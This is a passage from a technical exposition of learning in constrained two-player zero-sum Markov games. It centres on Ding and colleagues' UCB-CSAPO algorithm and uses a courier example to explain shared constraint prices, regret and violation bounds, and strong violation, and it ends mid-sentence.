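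With a shared limit, equilibria can also give different rewards, which doesn't happen in an ordinary zero-sum game. Suppose A uses vans all day and B uses none. This is a constrained Nash equilibrium because B can't add a van without breaking the limit and A has nothing to gain by changing. B's shares then add up to 1.5 − 0.6 = 0.9. With the roles swapped, they add up to 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25. Moving first never helps in an ordinary zero-sum game, but it does here because the first firm to commit can take the whole allowance.

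### Who should pay for a violation?

The usual way to deal with the limit is to add a priced penalty to the reward:

⟨q₁ · q₂, r⟩ + λ(⟨q₁, g⟩ + ⟨q₂, h⟩ − b).

This works for A, which wants the total to be small and so treats λ as a penalty on each van it uses. But B wants the total to be large, so the same term rewards B for each van. At λ = 0.22, A uses vans only in the morning, when they are worth 0.30 to it. B values its vans at 0.57, 0.47 and 0.37 and uses them all day. Total use is 4, which exceeds the limit of 3, so λ rises. Once λ passes 0.30, A stops using vans and B uses the full allowance of 3. If the town allowed only 2, B alone would break the limit every day, and both λ and B's reward would rise forever. Changing the plus sign to a minus would only give the reward to A instead.

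So somebody has to decide which player the penalty falls on, and the choice affects who wins. Altman and Solan (2009), in *Constrained Games*, showed that a player's own reward and constraints are not enough to define an equilibrium in such a game. The model must also specify how much each player cares whether the others meet their constraints. They compared three attitudes, including indifference, and found that these lead to entirely different equilibrium behaviour. For example, if the town fined only B for excess traffic, A might run extra vans just to get B into trouble.

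Ding and colleagues assume that the players compete for the reward but stand together against the constraint, an attitude they take from Altman and Solan. Both then give up some reward when the total is too high. To get this from a single function, they charge the price twice, with opposite signs:

ℒ(q₁, q₂; λ) = ⟨q₁ · q₂, r⟩ + λ(⟨q₁, g⟩ + ⟨q̂₂, h⟩ − b) − λ(⟨q̂₁, g⟩ + ⟨q₂, h⟩ − b).

The hats mark the players' current plans, which are fixed numbers here. A controls only q₁, so it can change only the first bracket, where each van adds λ to a total that A wants to keep low. B can change only the second bracket, where each van subtracts λ from a total that B wants to raise. Using vans now counts against both firms. At λ = 0.22, A uses vans in the morning, B uses them in the morning and afternoon, and total van use is exactly 3.

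If both players keep their current plans, the two brackets in this *generalised Lagrangian* are equal and cancel, so its value is just the reward, whatever λ is. λ still changes what each player would gain by switching plans. An ordinary gradient step on λ would do nothing, because the derivative of ℒ with respect to λ is zero at the current plans. Ding and colleagues avoid this by treating the two λ-terms separately. A step that raises λ in proportion to either bracket gives the same familiar rule, in which λ rises with the excess.

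### What a common price selects

Giving both players the same multiplier for the shared constraint is also a substantive choice. In static games, an equilibrium under constraints that depend on several players is called a *generalised Nash equilibrium*. *Learning Dynamic Games for Cooperative Iterative Tasks* (2026) sets out conditions for such an equilibrium in which each player has its own multiplier for the shared constraint, so two players can face the same limit but give it different weights.

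The equilibrium in which A has all the vans is of this kind. A keeps its vans on the road all day only if its price is at most 0.10, the value of its evening vans, and B stays off the road only if its price is at least 0.35, so no single price can do both. A common price brings the total to 3 only if it is between 0.20 and 0.25. The allowance then goes to the three uses that win the most parcels (B's morning, A's morning and B's afternoon), and B's shares add up to 1.8.

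Equilibria in which all players share the same multipliers are usually called *variational*. They form a subset of all generalised Nash equilibria, as *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* (2026) proves for convex games, and researchers often focus on them because the full set is hard to compute. *Chance-constrained Linear Quadratic Gaussian Games for Multi-robot Interaction under Uncertainty* (2025) takes the multipliers to be equal because all the robots share the constraints. In *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025), a virtual extra player sets one multiplier, which enters every real player's cost function. The generalised Lagrangian does much the same for two players with opposite aims, combining their two separate penalties into one function.

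For the couriers, the common price can be read as the price of a permit, so a firm uses vans whenever they earn more than the permit costs. This favors B, which gets two thirds of the allowance because its vans are slightly more effective. A town that wanted an even split would have to impose one.

### One episode, step by step

The algorithm starts with plans that spread probability evenly, and with the Lagrange multiplier λ and all counts at zero. At the start of each later episode, it has the plans q̂₁ and q̂₂, the multiplier λ, and the reward and cost functions from the previous episode.

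As in the single-agent algorithm, it first mixes a little of the uniform distribution into each plan:

q̃₁(x, a) = (1 − θ) q̂₁(x, a) + θ / (number of state-action pairs in that step).

With θ = 1/10,000 and four state-action pairs in a step, an entry that had fallen to zero becomes 0.000025.

Each player then takes a mirror-descent step, the gradual update that Qiu and colleagues use for a single agent. A scores every combination of state and action by

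φ₁ = V(q̂₂ · r) + λg,

and B by

φ₂ = −V(q̂₁ · r) + λh.

Here q̂₂ · r is the reward that A should expect from each of its own state-action pairs if B follows its last plan, and V sets the weight of the reward against the price. Low scores are good for both players, since the minus sign in φ₂ turns B's maximisation into a minimisation. Each chooses the new plan that minimises

η⟨q, φ⟩ + D(q, q̃),

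where η is the step size and D the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The plan must be one that some transition model in the player's own confidence set could produce, so a firm that has rarely used its vans may plan as if they hardly ever broke down.

For a run of T episodes, Ding and colleagues set V = L√T, η = 1/(TL) and θ = 1/T. With three steps a day and 10,000 days, V is 300 and η is 1/30,000. Because V multiplies the reward but not the constraint term, a penalty of λ = 120 per van is equivalent to losing 120/300 = 0.4 of a parcel share. Suppose A currently plans to use a van in the morning with probability 0.6. Compared with a bike, a morning van scores −300 × 0.30 = −90 for the parcels it wins and +120 for the penalty, a total of +30. A multiplies the van's weight by e^(−30/30,000), or about 0.999, and rescales, which lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.5998. At that rate, A would need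 almost 700 days to halve its odds of using a van.

The players next turn their plans into policies by the usual division. The outcome can differ from the plan if a player's expectations are wrong. Suppose A expects its vans to work on 80% of afternoons and plans to use them on 40%, so its policy is to use them on half of the afternoons when they work. If the vans work on only 60% of afternoons, A will use them on 30%.

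The price also moves before the day begins:

λ ← λ + ⟨q̂₁, g⟩ + ⟨q̂₂, h⟩ − b, but never below zero.

The plans in this formula are the new ones and the costs are from the previous episode. Here are updates from three separate days:

| Price before | A's planned cost | B's planned cost | Excess over b = 3 | Price after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.6 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| 75.0 | 1.3 | 1.4 | −0.3 | 74.7 |
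| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | −0.5 | 0 |

On the third day, the excess would have taken the price to −0.3, so the rule sets it to zero. The firms get no credit for the last 0.3 van-periods they left unused, although the cumulative violation counts them.

The price depends directly on what the players plan to use under their assumed models, and only indirectly on what they end up using. If A's confidence set is still wide, A can plan with a model that underestimates its costs, and the price will be too low for a time.

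Finally, both players carry out their policies and update their counts and confidence sets as a single agent would. Each player keeps its own epochs, and neither needs to estimate the other's transition probabilities. If the transitions depended on both players' actions, each player would have to learn about every joint action and would need to know the other's policy to write its list of valid plans.

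With small steps, the price takes a long time to curb van use. The couriers begin by choosing vans and bikes equally often, so their plans total exactly 3. The price starts at zero, and both couriers drift towards vans. In a 10,000-day run, the price climbs for about 450 days and peaks near 135. As it rises, the price equals the accumulated excess, so by the peak the couriers have planned about 135 more van-periods than the town allows. The peak is worth 0.45 per van, about twice the level that would hold the total at 3 in the long run. The couriers then swing below the cap.

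### Why the joint step splits in two

The mirror-descent step is written as one problem in which A minimises and B maximises at the same time. Players in such a problem usually can't optimise separately, but here they can because nothing links q₁ and q₂ any longer.

The reward ⟨q₁ · q₂, r⟩ contains products of the two plans. The algorithm replaces it with a linear approximation around the previous plans,

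⟨q₁ · q̂₂, r⟩ + ⟨q̂₁ · q₂, r⟩,

in which each player responds to what the other did last and makes no attempt to anticipate. The shared limit would also tie the players together, because the set of plans open to A would depend on B's choice. But the limit has moved into the price, where A's share λ⟨q₁, g⟩ and B's share λ⟨q₂, h⟩ are separate terms. The distance from the old plans is also one term for each player. What remains is a sum of something that depends only on q₁ and something that depends only on q₂, so the two players can solve their parts independently and get exactly the same answer.

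Each part is a *convex program*, a problem in which any local optimum is also the best overall. The objective is a linear function plus a convex distance, and the conditions on a plan are all linear, as they are for a single agent. Ding and colleagues solve each part in the same two stages as Qiu and colleagues, an exponential update and then a projection onto the nearest valid plan. They convert the projection into an equivalent problem with one unknown for each state and two for each transition. The only remaining condition is that the transition unknowns can't be negative.

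The approximation is accurate only if plans change little from one episode to the next, which is one reason the steps are so small. If B switched from bikes to vans between episodes, A would still be responding to B's plan to use bikes.

### What the players have to share

During an episode of UCB-CSAPO, each player chooses its actions using only its own state, like the players in the games that Altman and colleagues study, who never see one another's states or actions. The algorithm needs much more information between episodes.

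Both players must see the whole reward function for the day, including rewards for actions neither took. Courier A has to know how the parcels would have been split if it had used bikes in the morning and B had used vans, even if the opposite happened. This is easy in a simulator or a game with published rules, but nobody observes it in a real market, so the firms would have to estimate it. The function can also be large. If each player has 100 possible states and 5 actions in a step, the reward function for that step has 500 × 500 = 250,000 entries. The players must also learn their full cost functions, though each needs only its own for its mirror-descent step.

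The common price needs less information because it depends on just two numbers, ⟨q̂₁, g⟩ and ⟨q̂₂, h⟩. Each firm could send its number to the town, which would calculate λ and announce it. But a firm gains from a low price, so it has a reason to underreport. If A plans to use 2.0 van-periods but reports 1.0, while B truthfully reports 1.6, the total appears to be 2.6. The price then falls by 0.4 when it should have risen by 0.6. The method has no protection against this, since the analysis assumes that both players carry out the updates as written. To check the reports, the town would have to count vans itself, and that would show only the vans on the road, not what each firm plans.

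The plan is the hardest thing to share. To compute φ₁, A needs q̂₂, which reveals B's policy and B's beliefs about its own environment. A can't work out q̂₂ during play because it never sees B's states. But A only needs q̂₂ · r, the expected reward for each of its own state-action pairs, so a trusted referee could collect both plans and send each player only those rewards, which are 500 numbers per step in the larger example. This would reveal less, but each player could still infer something about what its rival intends to do.

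A competitor would have good reason to refuse to share its plan. The algorithm uses the plan from the previous episode, but plans change so slowly that it is nearly the same as the current one. If the couriers also had to choose which district to serve first, a firm that knew its rival's probabilities could exploit any imbalance in them. This knowledge would give no advantage at an equilibrium, but the players are using the algorithm because they haven't reached one yet. Rival firms that exchanged their plans every evening might also face questions from a competition authority.

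UCB-CSAPO therefore seems best suited to cases where one organisation controls both sides, for example when a developer trains two programs against each other in a simulator and wants to cap their combined resource use. It could also suit a platform that runs the updates for its users. For genuine rivals, it describes what they could learn with a trusted intermediary. Some other games need less communication. In Jordan and Kamgarpour's method, players use only the gradients of their own rewards and of the shared constraints. This method applies to potential games, where one function tracks every player's gain from changing its strategy. It must start from a joint strategy that is already within the limits, and it does no exploring because it assumes exact gradients.

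The method has two smaller requirements. The first is the Slater condition, which is easy to check for the couriers because two firms that use only bikes leave a margin of 3. The second is that the players know the number of episodes, since V, η and θ depend on it. If they don't, they can guess a number and restart with double the guess each time they reach it. Ding and colleagues note that this "doubling trick" changes their bounds only by logarithmic factors.

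### A separate limit for each player

In a variant of the algorithm, each player has its own limit, ⟨q₁, g⟩ ≤ b₁ and ⟨q₂, h⟩ ≤ b₂, and its own price. Responsibility is now clear, and the Lagrangian is simpler:

⟨q₁ · q₂, r⟩ + λ₁(⟨q₁, g⟩ − b₁) − λ₂(⟨q₂, h⟩ − b₂).

Player A has a penalty weight λ₁, and player B has a penalty weight λ₂. Each weight rises when that player exceeds its own limit and falls when the player is under it, but never drops below zero. The rest of the algorithm stays the same. Each player must also have a policy that meets its own limit with a margin.

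Suppose the town gives each courier its own limit of 1.5 van-periods a day. If they plan to use 2.0 and 1.6, λ₁ rises by 0.5 and λ₂ by 0.1, whereas the common price rose by 0.6 for both. If they plan to use 2.0 and 1.0, the common price wouldn't change, because the total is 3. With separate limits, λ₁ still rises by 0.5, because the second firm's unused allowance no longer offsets the first firm's excess, and λ₂ falls by 0.5 unless it reaches zero first.

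Splitting the limit also gives the game a single value again, as in an ordinary zero-sum game, because neither firm can use up the other's part of the limit. Each uses vans every morning and on half of its afternoons, and B's shares add up to 1.5 + 0.475 − 0.4 = 1.575, compared with 1.8 under the common price. An afternoon van-period is worth 0.20 to A and 0.25 to B, so both would benefit from a trade if they could compensate each other in something other than parcels. Within the game, no trade can benefit both, because whatever B gains A loses.

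Each player can now calculate its own Lagrange multiplier without hearing from the other, and has less to gain from misreporting. It still needs the other's plan to work out its expected reward, so the players must keep sharing their plans, the most sensitive information they exchange. *Multi-Agent Learning in Contextual Games under Unknown Constraints* (2023) makes the players more independent by having each run its own learning algorithm under constraints on its own actions. If each algorithm keeps both its average regret and its average violation small, the players' joint record of play approximates a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which no player would do better by committing in advance to a fixed policy while the others kept to the record. This is a weaker result than a constrained Nash equilibrium because the players' actions in the record can be correlated in ways that players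 who randomise independently couldn't reproduce.

The variant works because each player's limit depends only on that player's own behaviour. If the town limited A's delays and B's vans helped cause the traffic jams, B could push A over its limit even if A changed nothing. That would be a non-shared coupled constraint, the type that makes even two-player zero-sum games intractable. Giving A its own penalty would not help if B caused the violation.

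## How are the regret and violation bounds proved, and what do they guarantee?

The main theorem of Ding and colleagues bounds the regret and the violation of UCB-CSAPO by the same expression. Let S₁ and S₂ be the two players' numbers of states, and A₁ and A₂ their numbers of actions. (The paper has |X|, |Y|, |A| and |B|.) The players use the settings from the previous section, V = L√T, η = 1/(TL) and θ = 1/T, and some pair of policies meets the limit with a margin ξ. Then, with probability at least 1 − p, regret and violation after T episodes are both at most of order

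(S₁ + S₂) L √(T(A₁ + A₂)),

apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem requires at least as many episodes as either player has state-action pairs. In the variant with a separate limit for each player, the same expression bounds the regret and each player's own violation.

The bound is informative only for long runs. The reward in each step lies between 0 and 1, so the regret can't exceed L per episode, or LT in total, however badly the players choose. The bound is below LT only when

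T > (S₁ + S₂)²(A₁ + A₂).

With 20 states and 4 actions per player, the threshold is 40² × 8 = 12,800 episodes. Before that, the theorem does not rule out that the players have learned nothing. The bound falls to a tenth of the worst case after 1.28 million episodes, and to a hundredth after 128 million. Because the method counts the states of each step separately, a player with 20 possible situations in each of ten steps has about 200 states, which raises the threshold to 1.28 million. For the couriers, with 6 states and 2 actions each, the threshold is 576 days. These figures ignore constants and logarithms, which matter a great deal.

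### Model error

Because a player's transition model may be wrong, its plan q̂ can differ from the occupancy measure q that its policy actually produces. The proof starts by separating the two:

Regret(T) = Σₜ ⟨q̂₁ᵗ · q₂⋆ − q₁⋆ · q̂₂ᵗ, rᵗ⟩ + Σₜ ⟨(q₁ᵗ − q̂₁ᵗ) · q₂⋆, rᵗ⟩ + Σₜ ⟨q₁⋆ · (q̂₂ᵗ − q₂ᵗ), rᵗ⟩.

The sum containing both plans is the regret the players would have if their plans always came true. The other two sums are the two players' model errors. Since no reward is above 1, courier A's model error is at most the total absolute difference between q₁ and q̂₁ over the run.

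Early mistakes matter more than late ones. If A overestimates the chance that its vans survive the morning, its plan is also wrong about the afternoon and the evening. In the proof, an error in the first step therefore counts L times and an error in the last step counts once.

On each visit to a state-action pair, the error in the transition model is at most about the radius of the confidence set. If the player has visited the pair N times and there are n possible next states, the radius is √(n/N) times a logarithmic factor. Over N visits, the fractions add up to

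1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … + 1/√N < 2√N.

For 10,000 visits the sum is about 199, so the average error per visit is about 2% of the initial error. The players revise their confidence sets only when a visit count doubles, which raises the factor from 2 to about 2.4.

In each step of the day, A's visits to all its state-action pairs add up to T. The sum of √N over the pairs is largest when A spreads its visits evenly, and it then equals √(T × number of pairs). The number of pairs is the number of states in that step times A₁. Multiplying by √n, where n is the number of states in the next step, gives

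√(states in this step × states in the next step) × √(A₁T).

The first square root is at most the average of the two state counts, so adding up all the steps gives at most S₁√(A₁T). Counting early errors repeatedly multiplies this by up to L, so A's total model error is of order L S₁√(A₁T). (Random differences between A's actual and expected visits add only a term of order L²√T.) The factor S₁ combines one √S₁ from the number of pairs A has to explore with another from the number of next states, because a distribution over many outcomes takes longer to estimate.

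### The optimisation part

What remains is the regret of the plans themselves. It is a sum of two one-player regrets:

⟨q̂₁ · q₂⋆ − q₁⋆ · q̂₂, r⟩ = ⟨(q̂₁ − q₁⋆) · q̂₂, r⟩ + ⟨q̂₁ · (q₂⋆ − q̂₂), r⟩.

The first term on the right is what A loses by not playing q₁⋆ against B's current plan, and the second is what B loses by not playing q₂⋆ against A's. The reward from the two current plans, ⟨q̂₁ · q̂₂, r⟩, appears once with each sign and cancels. Each player therefore faces a one-player problem with rewards that change from day to day, which mirror descent can handle.

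A mirror-descent step minimises a score plus a distance from the old plan, so the benchmark plans can't do better on that combined measure. This gives an inequality for each episode:

V × (regret of the plans) + λ × (excess of the plans) ≤ λ × (excess of the benchmark) + (fall in distance to the benchmark)/η + small terms.

The update of the Lagrange multiplier gives another. Since λ changes by the excess of the plans, which is at most 2L in size,

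½(new λ² − old λ²) ≤ λ × (excess of the plans) + 2L².

When we add the two inequalities, the excess of the plans cancels. We then sum over all episodes. The falls in distance can't add up to more than the distance at the start, which is at most LK with K = log(S₁A₁) + log(S₂A₂). The changes in ½λ² add up to half the square of the final multiplier, which is never negative, so we can drop it. Dividing by V leaves

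regret of the plans ≤ (1/V) Σₜ λₜ × (excess of the benchmark in episode t) + terms of order L√T.

The sum on the right is the multiplier-weighted term, which also appears in the single-agent bound of Qiu and colleagues. With random costs, each product is zero or negative on average, but the sum can still be positive by chance. If no single product is larger than c, a standard concentration inequality shows that the sum exceeds order c√T only with small probability. Here c is about 2L times the largest multiplier, so the regret bound depends on keeping λ bounded.

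For the couriers, this term is never positive because a van always counts as 1 and a bike as 0. The term would matter if the town counted vans with faulty sensors, or if a van's contribution to congestion depended on the weather.

### Keeping the price down

The Slater condition provides the bound on λ. The same inequality holds if we replace the benchmark with a pair of plans that meets the limit with margin ξ. (For the couriers, ξ = 3.) The average excess of this pair is −ξ or lower, and the most its rewards can differ from those of the current plans is L per episode. So, on average,

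change in ½λ² ≤ VL − ξλ + other terms.

When λ is well above VL/ξ, the right-hand side is negative and λ tends to fall. With V = L√T, VL/ξ equals L²√T/ξ, which is 300 for the couriers over 10,000 days. In the previous section's run, λ peaked near 135.

One of the "other terms", the fall in distance to the Slater pair divided by η, can be of order L²T in a single episode. But the distance can't keep falling, so Ding and colleagues look at √T episodes at a time, over which the term averages order L²√T per episode, the same order as VL. They show that if λ starts the window above a threshold of order L²√T/ξ, it falls by at least ξ√T/4 on average by the end of the window. This bound allows for the small chance that the confidence sets don't contain the true models.

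Even if λ falls on average, it can occasionally rise a lot. The proof therefore uses a 2017 result by Hao Yu, Michael Neely and Xiaohan Wei, which shows that a random process rarely gets far above a threshold if its steps are limited in size and it drifts downwards when above that threshold. Since λ moves by at most 2L per episode, it stays below order L²√T/ξ throughout the run with high probability, up to logarithmic factors.

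The constants in this step are very large. Over 10,000 days, λ can't exceed 30,000 for the couriers, because the firms have 6 van-periods a day between them and can overshoot the limit by at most 3 a day. The paper's formula gives a much weaker bound of about 378,000, with a 5% chance that the overall guarantee fails. The formula gives the tighter bound only for runs longer than about 2.7 million days, whereas the orders of magnitude alone suggest 576 days. The paper and its appendices contain no experiments, so they don't show how much smaller regret and violation are in practice.

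### From the price to the violation

The price serves as a running tally of the excess here too, but the update applies the new plans to the previous episode's costs, while the violation applies each episode's plans to that episode's own costs. The difference is no larger than the distance the plans move between episodes:

Σₜ (excess of the plans in episode t) ≤ final λ + total movement of the plans.

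Most of the time the plans change very little. Between revisions of the confidence sets, they change by at most about 2L/√T + 2λ/T per episode, which adds up to 2L√T plus twice the average value of λ over the run.

A player's plan can jump by as much as 2L when a new epoch starts. One player has at most S₁A₁ log(8T/(S₁A₁)) epochs, and the other has the same bound with S₂ and A₂. With 20 states and 4 actions for each player, the bound is about 570 epochs per player in 12,800 episodes. Ding and colleagues use a looser bound of order √(S₁A₁T), which is enough for their theorem.

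Finally, the players' actual costs differ from their planned costs. The bound on model error also covers this difference, since costs per step are also between 0 and 1. The violation is at most the sum of the final λ, twice the average λ, the movement of the plans and the model errors, each of order √T.

### Where the square roots come from

The table lists the terms in the regret bound. The last column shows each term after substituting V = L√T, η = 1/(TL) and θ = 1/T. The first and last rows omit constants and logarithms.

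| Source of regret | General form | After substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | Sum of the confidence radii | L S₁√(A₁T) + L S₂√(A₂T) |
| Distance of the starting plans from the benchmark | LK(1 + θT)/(ηV) | 2LK√T |
| Movement of the plans | ηVLT | L√T |
| Movement of the price | 2L²T/V | 2L√T |
| Mixing in the uniform distribution | 4θLT | 4L |
| Price-weighted term | L√T × (largest λ)/V | L²√T/ξ |

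The product ηV determines how strongly the plans react to each day's rewards. The players are slow to leave their starting plans if it is too small and overreact to each day if it is too large. Setting ηV = 1/√T makes both losses grow like √T. V alone balances regret against violation. Raising V reduces the loss from movement of the dual variable, but it also raises the level VL/ξ that the dual variable may reach, and therefore the violation bound.

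The margin ξ appears in the last row but not in the theorem. Ding and colleagues treat it as a constant and use L ≤ S₁ + S₂ to absorb the remaining L²√T into the main expression. With the margin written out, both bounds are of order

L(S₁ + S₂)√(T(A₁ + A₂)) + L²√T/ξ.

With 20 states and 4 actions per player again, and ten steps per episode, the extra term raises the threshold from 12,800 to about 15,200 episodes if ξ is 1, and to about 1.24 million if ξ is 0.01. Small margins are common in safety problems because costs can't be negative, so ξ can't exceed the limit b. If expected harm is capped at 0.02, for example, the margin is at most 0.02.

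### Does low regret mean the players are near an equilibrium?

Ding and colleagues describe the goal as finding an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium and use regret to measure the approximation error. But their regret compares the players with one fixed equilibrium, and a pair of policies can have zero regret while being far from any equilibrium.

Suppose the couriers also choose each morning whether to start in the north or the south of the town. B gets a reward of 1 if both choose the same district and 0 otherwise. In equilibrium, each courier chooses either district with probability 0.5. Now suppose both always go north. Against an equilibrium opponent, A's choice would concede 0.5 on average and B's would win 0.5. The regret is therefore 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 each day, even though B always wins and A could stop this by going south.

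*Provable Self-Play Algorithms for Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (Bai and Jin, 2020) uses a stricter regret for games without constraints, which compares each episode's policies with the best responses to them. B's best response to a northbound A earns 1, and A's best response to a northbound B concedes 0, so this regret is 1 per day.

The shared limit adds a difficulty because the couriers' van game has several equilibria. Regret in this game is the total parcel share won by vans in the benchmark minus the total won by the vans actually used. If the benchmark is the equilibrium in which A has all the vans, its total is 0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.60. Suppose each firm uses vans only in the morning. They win 0.30 and 0.35, so the regret is 0.60 − 0.65 = −0.05 per day, and they use only two of the three permitted van-periods. Yet B could gain another 0.25 by using a van in the afternoon,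 without exceeding the limit.

As with a single agent, breaking the limit can make the regret negative. If both firms use vans all day, the vans win 1.35 and total van use is 6. Even against the common-price equilibrium, where vans win 0.90, the regret is then −0.45 per day. The bound on violation limits this effect. With a fixed reward function and a common-price equilibrium as the benchmark, each unit of excess can lower the regret by at most the equilibrium price. For the couriers, the lowest such price is 0.20, so a violation of order √T can offset a loss of order √T at most.

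The proof supports a stronger result than the theorem because it never uses the fact that the benchmark pair is an equilibrium, only that it respects the limit on average. With a slightly larger logarithmic factor, the regret bound therefore holds simultaneously for all pairs that respect the limit on average, including pairs we choose after the run.

Assume that the reward function r is the same in every episode, and let m₁ and m₂ be the averages of the players' true occupancy measures over the run. Take any alternative plan u₁ for A that respects the limit when B plays m₂. With (u₁, m₂) as the benchmark, the regret bound becomes

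⟨m₁ · m₂, r⟩ − ⟨u₁ · m₂, r⟩ ≤ (regret bound)/T.

The left-hand side is what A would gain by switching from m₁ to u₁. The same argument with (m₁, u₂) bounds B's gain. So neither player can gain more than order 1/√T by switching to a plan that keeps the pair within the limit, and the averages exceed the limit by at most order 1/√T. This is an approximate constrained Nash equilibrium. The regret bound also rules out couriers who always go north, since they would have a regret of 1 per day relative to the pair "A south, B north".

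To play the averages, each firm can pick one past day at random and repeat the policy it used then. The firms must pick their days independently, because if they picked the same day, their choices would be correlated and the argument would no longer apply. The argument doesn't show that the policies from the final day are close to an equilibrium.

The argument fails if the rewards change arbitrarily, which the theorem allows. Suppose B wins when the districts match on odd days and when they differ on even days. Over an even number of days, every pair of fixed choices gives B the same total, so every pair is an equilibrium in hindsight and finding one is trivial. When rewards change, the theorem is better understood as a guarantee about lost reward than as a method for finding equilibria.

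### How close is the bound to the best possible?

Ding and colleagues note that their bound has the best possible dependence on T, that its factor √(A₁ + A₂) matches a known lower bound, and that only its dependence on the number of states is too large. For two-player games without constraints, Bai and Jin prove a lower bound of order √(S(A₁ + A₂)T), where S is the number of states the players share. But their lower bound is for a stricter definition of regret, under which regret can be large even when it is zero under the definition Ding and colleagues use.

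A lower bound for the weaker regret follows from a reduction to a one-player problem. If B has only one action and the limit is so loose that it never matters, the game's regret is the ordinary one-player regret. The best known lower bound for one-player problems is of order L√(S₁A₁T), so no algorithm for the game can do better in general. *B²OMD* (Zhang, 2026) notes that the hard cases behind this bound all have the same losses and differ only in their transitions, so letting the players see the whole reward function, as UCB-CSAPO does, doesn't help.

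For two players with 20 states and 4 actions each, the lower bound is about 9L√T and the theorem's bound is about 113L√T, ignoring constants and logarithms. The theorem's bound is therefore about 13 times the lower bound, and this ratio grows with the square root of the number of states, S. The bound for the single-agent method of Qiu and colleagues also exceeds this lower bound by a factor of √S. They found a larger factor, √(LS), using an older lower bound.

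In *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes*, Rosenberg and Mansour (2019) noted that their one-player bound was optimal in the number of episodes and actions, but they could not show the same for the number of states. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Bandit Feedback and Unknown Transition*, then obtained a bound of the same order when the learner sees only the losses of the actions it takes, and listed the gap in the number of states as an open problem.

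Two papers from November 2026 remove the extra factor of √S from the regret bound for one player without constraints. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Adversarial MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li and Tsuchiya, 2026) proves a bound of order L√(SAT) with high probability, and Zhang proves a bound of the same order for the expected regret. Both papers attribute the extra √S to the step that bounds the model error by the width of the confidence set. The same step adds the second √S₁ to UCB-CSAPO's bound.

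Li and Tsuchiya instead have the learner estimate the loss caused by its model error by comparing the value its model predicted after an action with the value of the state it reached. It adds this estimate to the losses it minimises, so the optimisation step accounts for the model error. The transition estimates then need only a fixed relative accuracy, and the learner can stop updating each one after observing that transition a set number of times. Zhang keeps the policy fixed for blocks of episodes and adds a similar correction. The remaining error is then bounded by a squared distance between transition models, and the total no longer grows like √T.

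The better rate helps only in very long runs. Li and Tsuchiya's bound has an additional term of order L²S³A² × max(SA, L²), which hardly depends on T. For 20 states, 4 actions and 5 steps, this term is 256 million. Since regret can't exceed 5 per episode, the bound is trivial for roughly the first 51 million episodes. The older bound, of order LS√(AT), becomes informative after about 1,600 episodes.

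Neither paper deals with constraints or a second learner. A constrained learner also makes errors in its model of the costs, and these add directly to the violation, so a similar correction would have to cover costs as well as rewards. Zuo and Stradi's October 2026 analysis of a single constrained agent still has a model error of order LS√(AT).

No comparable lower bound is available for the violation in these games. Such a bound would show how much violation is unavoidable for players who also keep their regret low. Ding and colleagues list sharper algorithms and lower bounds as future work.

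## How much unsafe behaviour does a violation bound still allow?

The bound on UCB-CSAPO's violation limits only the net excess over a whole run. Suppose the two couriers, who may use 3 van-periods a day between them, use 4 on every odd day and 2 on every even day. The cumulative violation is zero after every even day, although the couriers break the limit on half of all days. If they instead use 3.5 van-periods a day for six days and none on the seventh, the 3 unused van-periods cancel the six excesses of 0.5. The cumulative violation is then zero at the end of the week, although the couriers were over the limit on six days out of seven.

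*Strong violation* adds up each episode's excess and gives no credit for episodes below the limit:

Strong violation(T) = Σₜ [C(πₜ) − b]₊

For the couriers who alternate between 4 and 2, the strong violation is T/2, or 5,000 over 10,000 days. Regret also has a strong version, Σₜ [R(π⋆) − R(πₜ)]₊, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one and so offset losses in other episodes. In the cyclist example, OptDual-CMDP eventually sends car 1 out immediately in about one episode in three, which keeps the net regret and violation close to zero. Over 10,000 such episodes, the strong regret is about 1,111 and the strong violation about 67.

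Whether the offsetting matters depends on the harm. A road authority that counts collisions has little reason to object, since the best policy within the cap would lead to the same expected number, 200 in 10,000 encounters. Other harms don't add up in this way. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, mention power grids, where exceeding a threshold causes mechanical or thermal stress, and automated anaesthesia, where even a few severe breaches may do irreversible damage. A low cap also limits how much can be offset. Because costs can't be negative, a collision-free encounter at the junction is only 0.02 below the cap, and it takes twelve of them to offset one encounter with an expected 0.26 collisions.

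Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* that a bound on strong violation also limits the number of seriously unsafe episodes. If the strong violation is at most B, no more than B/ε episodes can exceed the limit by ε or more. With B = √T, for example, at most 1,000 episodes in a run of 10,000 can exceed the limit by 0.1 or more. A bound on the net excess does not limit the number of such episodes.

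### Why the price and the policy oscillate

The offsetting in the bounds for primal-dual methods reflects how these methods cycle above and below the risk cap. When the multiplier on the risk constraint is about 16.7, going at once and waiting are worth the same to car 1. This is the right multiplier, but it gives the car no reason to settle on the right mix of the two options. The policy and the multiplier both stop changing only when both are right at the same time, which seldom happens. If the car goes at once too often, the multiplier rises. By the time the risk has come down to the cap, the multiplier is at its peak, so the car keeps getting more cautious and the risk falls well below the cap. The multiplier then falls too far, and the cycle starts again.

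A toy model shows the pattern. Let x be the excess risk and y the gap between the price and its right level, in units that make the two comparable. In each step,

x ← x − ηy and y ← y + ηx,

where both updates use the old values. The quantity x² + y² grows by a factor of 1 + η² per step, so the pair circles the solution and drifts slowly outwards. With η = 0.1, its distance from the solution grows by 64% in 100 steps. Over a full circle, x averages out to nearly zero, which is why bounds on the net excess can still hold. A smaller η slows the circling but never brings the pair closer. (In a real algorithm, the limits on probabilities and prices stop the outward drift.) Müller and colleagues saw the same thing in simulations of the standard method, where the learning rate changed how fast the policy oscillated but not how far.

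### Damping the oscillation

Müller and colleagues damp the oscillation by adding a term to the Lagrangian:

ℒ(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − b) + τ(H(π) + λ²/2)

H(π) is the policy's *entropy*, a measure of how random its choices are, and τ is a small weight. The agent now earns a little for randomising, so at any given price one particular mix is best. The other part of the new term makes the price leak:

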